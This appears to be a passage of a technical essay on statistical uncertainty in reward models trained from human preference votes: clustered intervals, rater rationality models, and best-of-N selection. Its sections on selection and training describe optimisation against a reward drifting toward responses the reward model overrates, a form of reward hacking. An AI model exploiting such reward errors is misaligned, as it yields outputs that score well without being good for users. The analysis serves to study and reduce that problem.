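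Asking people to choose the best of three solves the problem. If the three utilities are independent, people choose the short response a third of the time. If the utilities of the two long responses have a correlation of 0.9, people choose the short one 45% of the time, because the long ones split the votes of people who like length. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such choices identify all the means and correlations, and give an efficient way to estimate them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result by Qin and colleagues: pairwise votes can't identify hidden types of rater, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

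These results are consistent with Cattelan's estimates of correlated tastes for universities, because she knew which comparisons came from the same student. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose one person compares the short response with each long one, and their utilities stay the same. The short response then wins both votes or loses both 90% of the time, compared with 67% if the utilities were independent. A developer who has pairwise votes with rater identifiers can therefore learn something about correlations without collecting three-way choices.

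Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some votes are for the more helpful response and others for the more harmless one. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of vote scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when they compared average scores, but 13% when they compared the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

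The width of such a distribution reflects disagreement, or a mixture of instructions, so unlike a standard error, it wouldn't shrink to zero with more votes. The method also treats the scores of the two responses in a pair as independent draws, which one can't confirm from anonymous pairwise votes.

### An interval for a linear reward

Suppose the developer accepts the best-fitting pooled reward as the target. The simplest case is a reward r(x, y) = ηᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features and η holds their weights, as when a developer trains only the network's last layer. Training is then the same logistic regression as for a leaderboard, except that each vote's row x_v becomes z_v, the features of the first response minus those of the second. With y_v and p_v again standing for the outcome and the fitted probability that the first response wins, the interval follows in four steps:

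1. Choose the estimate η̂ that makes Σ (y_v − p_v) z_v equal to zero.
2. In a large sample, the error in η̂ is approximately H⁻¹ Σ u_v. Here H is the curvature matrix from the leaderboard calculation, with z_v in place of x_v, and u_v = (y_v − p_v) z_v is one vote's contribution, with p_v calculated from the target weights.
3. By the central limit theorem, the sum of the contributions is roughly normal. Standard software calculates its variance by adding up the variances of the single contributions. If the model is right, the total is H, so the variance of η̂ is V = H⁻¹.
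4. For two responses whose features differ by d, the 95% interval for the reward difference is dᵀη̂ ± 1.96 √(dᵀVd).

Step 3 assumes independence, because the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances only if the contributions are uncorrelated. When comparisons share raters and prompts, the analyst keeps the estimate η̂ but replaces H⁻¹ with the sandwich variance used for leaderboards, clustered by rater and by prompt.

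Suppose a reward model has one feature, length, measured in standard deviations. The data are 10,000 votes from 100 raters on 500 prompts. Each rater casts 100 votes, and each prompt has one pair of responses, which receives 20 votes. The longer response wins slightly more than half of the votes, and the estimated effect of length is 0.08. If all votes were independent, the variance of this estimate would be about 4/10,000, or 0.0004.

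Now suppose raters' tastes for length have a standard deviation of 0.3, which adds 0.3²/100, or 0.0009, to the variance. Suppose also that other qualities of the responses shift the log-odds on each prompt with a standard deviation of 0.8, which adds 0.8²/500, or 0.0013. The standard error is then about 0.051 instead of 0.020. For a response two standard deviations longer than the alternative, the estimated reward difference is 0.16, with a naive interval from 0.08 to 0.24 and a clustered interval from −0.04 to 0.36.

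The clustered calculation needs many more raters and prompts than features. It is reasonable with one feature and 100 raters. With 2,000 features and 100 raters, the model can fit each rater's votes so closely that the residuals greatly understate how much raters differ.

### Fully trained networks

Developers usually train the whole network, not just the final weights, so the votes determine the features as well as their weights. The four steps then no longer apply. Many different settings of the network produce the same scores, so H has no inverse. Training also normally stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the equation in step 1 doesn't hold.

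An analyst can still calculate an interval from the last layer alone, but it covers only the uncertainty in the final weights, with the features held fixed. If the network learned to represent length in great detail because of one very active rater's votes, the interval wouldn't reflect that.

A more complete check is to redraw raters and prompts as in the pigeonhole bootstrap, retrain the whole network on each sample, and see how much the reward difference varies. Twenty retrainings would estimate its standard deviation to within about 16%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The bootstrap proofs for averages don't extend to a large network, so the result is better treated as a measure of stability than as an exact confidence interval. Retraining on the same votes from new random starting points measures only the randomness of training, not how the reward difference would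 change with other raters.

### Estimating rewards and rationality together

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals for a model in which raters differ in *rationality*, meaning how closely their votes follow the reward. The first response wins with probability

σ( c(w) · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] ),

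where w describes the rater or the context of the vote, and c(w) is the rationality. At c = 0 the rater votes at random, and a negative c means that the rater tends to choose the worse response. Rationality is a linear function of w, such as the rater's age and education. One term has a fixed weight, because otherwise doubling c and halving every reward would give the same probabilities.

The loss is convex in the reward weights when rationality is fixed, and convex in the rationality weights when the reward is fixed, but not in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between small steps that improve the reward and small steps that improve rationality. Liu and colleagues prove that it approaches the true values if it starts close enough to them and the two sets of weights don't interact too strongly. After enough steps, the remaining squared error is proportional to 1/n for n votes.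 The estimates are then approximately normal, with the same variance as maximum likelihood estimates, and the interval for a reward allows for the uncertainty in rationality. In simulations with three features, 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time with 200 votes, and about 95% of the time with 600.

The model allows raters to differ in care or expertise, but it has only one reward function, so it can't treat two tastes as equally valid. It could reproduce the 60/40 example exactly if the rater profiles separated the two groups. The reward difference would be 2, with a rationality of 1 for the majority and −2.5 for the minority. The "true" reward would then be the majority's opinion, and the minority would appear irrational.

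The theory assumes that the n votes are independent draws, each with its own rater profile. Repeated votes by one person violate this assumption, but this would matter little if the profile captured every difference between raters. A person's votes would then be independent given the profile and the responses, with known probabilities, and their contributions in step 3 would be uncorrelated. But two people of the same age and education can have different tastes, and whatever the profile misses affects all of a person's votes.

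This matters for their main application, in which Liu and colleagues trained the model on PRISM, with 42,306 pairs from 1,500 people, or about 28 per person. They made the pairs by comparing the scores a person gave to several responses to one prompt, so pairs also share responses. They estimate that rationality is 0.252 higher for raters aged 45 to 54 than for the baseline group, with an interval from 0.247 to 0.257. If 200 raters were in this age group and their individual rationality had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the choice of those 200 people alone would give a margin of ±0.014, almost three times the reported ±0.005. Clustering by rater isn't a simple remedy, because the reward has 2,048 features and there are only 1,500 raters.

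Liu and colleagues' interval for a reward difference can also be too wide. They add the variances of the two estimated rewards but leave out the covariance, reasoning that the responses come from different language models. But both estimates use the same weights η̂, so their errors are related regardless of where the responses came from. Step 4 avoids this problem by using the difference in features. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, Liu and colleagues report an interval from −1.138 to 1.183. If the errors in the two estimates had equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the correct margin under their other assumptions would be about 0.37 instead of 1.16. Ignoring repeated raters usually makes intervals too narrow, but there is no reason to expect this to offset the effect of the missing covariance.

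### Selecting responses by their scores

A small error in a reward can become important when a developer uses the reward to select responses. In *best-of-N* selection, which Wu used in his test of reversed labels, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt. This favours both good responses and those that the reward model overrates.

Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of 128 scores is 3.67 above the mean, but only half of that, 1.83, is true quality. If the scores had no error, the selected response's quality would be 2.59 above the mean on average.

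Averaging several reward models helps only if their errors differ. If five models had independent errors, the selected response would be 2.37 above average in quality. If all five learned the same error from the same labels, such as a dominant rater's preference for short answers, averaging would leave the figure at 1.83. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues recommends averaging only to reduce sensitivity to the errors of any one reward model.

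Training a language model against the reward involves a similar search. According to the survey, as training changes the model, it may also produce responses that were rare or absent in the voting data. Accuracy on held-out votes is then little evidence that the reward scores those responses correctly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, which limits this problem but doesn't correct the reward.

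Another option is to select the response with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest score. The benefit depends on which standard error the developer uses. In the example with one feature, a response four standard deviations longer than average gains 0.32 for its length. The lower bound on that gain is 0.16 with the naive standard error and −0.08 with the clustered one, so length no longer helps once the developer accounts for clustering. Clustering makes this difference because the 100 raters disagreed about length. If they had all shared a taste that other people lack, they would have voted alike, and the developer could not detect the problem from any standard error calculated from those votes.

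Liu, Lu and Sun tested selection by lower bound on 805 prompts with up to 128 responses each. They scored the selected responses with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, instead of human judges. They tried plain best-of-N and three versions with an added penalty, each at five values of N. The lower bound gave a higher average score in 17 of the 20 comparisons. For plain best-of-N, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%.

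This is modest evidence in favour of lower bounds. Liu and colleagues report no standard errors for these averages, and the 20 comparisons reuse the same prompts and pool of responses. Under plain best-of-N, the average score from the separate reward model fell from 294.7 with 40 responses to 244.3 with 128, as one would expect if a wider search finds more of the first reward model's errors. With lower bounds, it fell from 299.8 to 249.7, so most of the decline remained. The bounds used standard errors that assumed independent votes, so the experiment doesn't show how well a clustered bound would do.

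Developers may use earlier votes to choose the next comparisons, because a vote on a closely matched pair is more informative than one on a pair with an obvious winner. The number of votes on each response then depends on how earlier votes turned out, so the usual central limit theorem may not apply, even if every vote comes from a different person. For example, if a developer stops testing any response that loses its first three votes, a good response that loses them by chance never gets the votes that would correct its score. A poor response that wins early by chance stays in testing, and later votes correct its score.

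Clustering by rater and prompt doesn't correct for this selection, and methods for adaptive collection often assume that votes are independent given the reward and the rater's reliability. The 2026 survey concludes that valid inference with adaptive collection, very uneven prompts and differing raters "remains largely open". Until methods for this exist, a developer can set aside a random sample of prompts and raters, collect their votes by a fixed rule, and use only those votes to check the reward.
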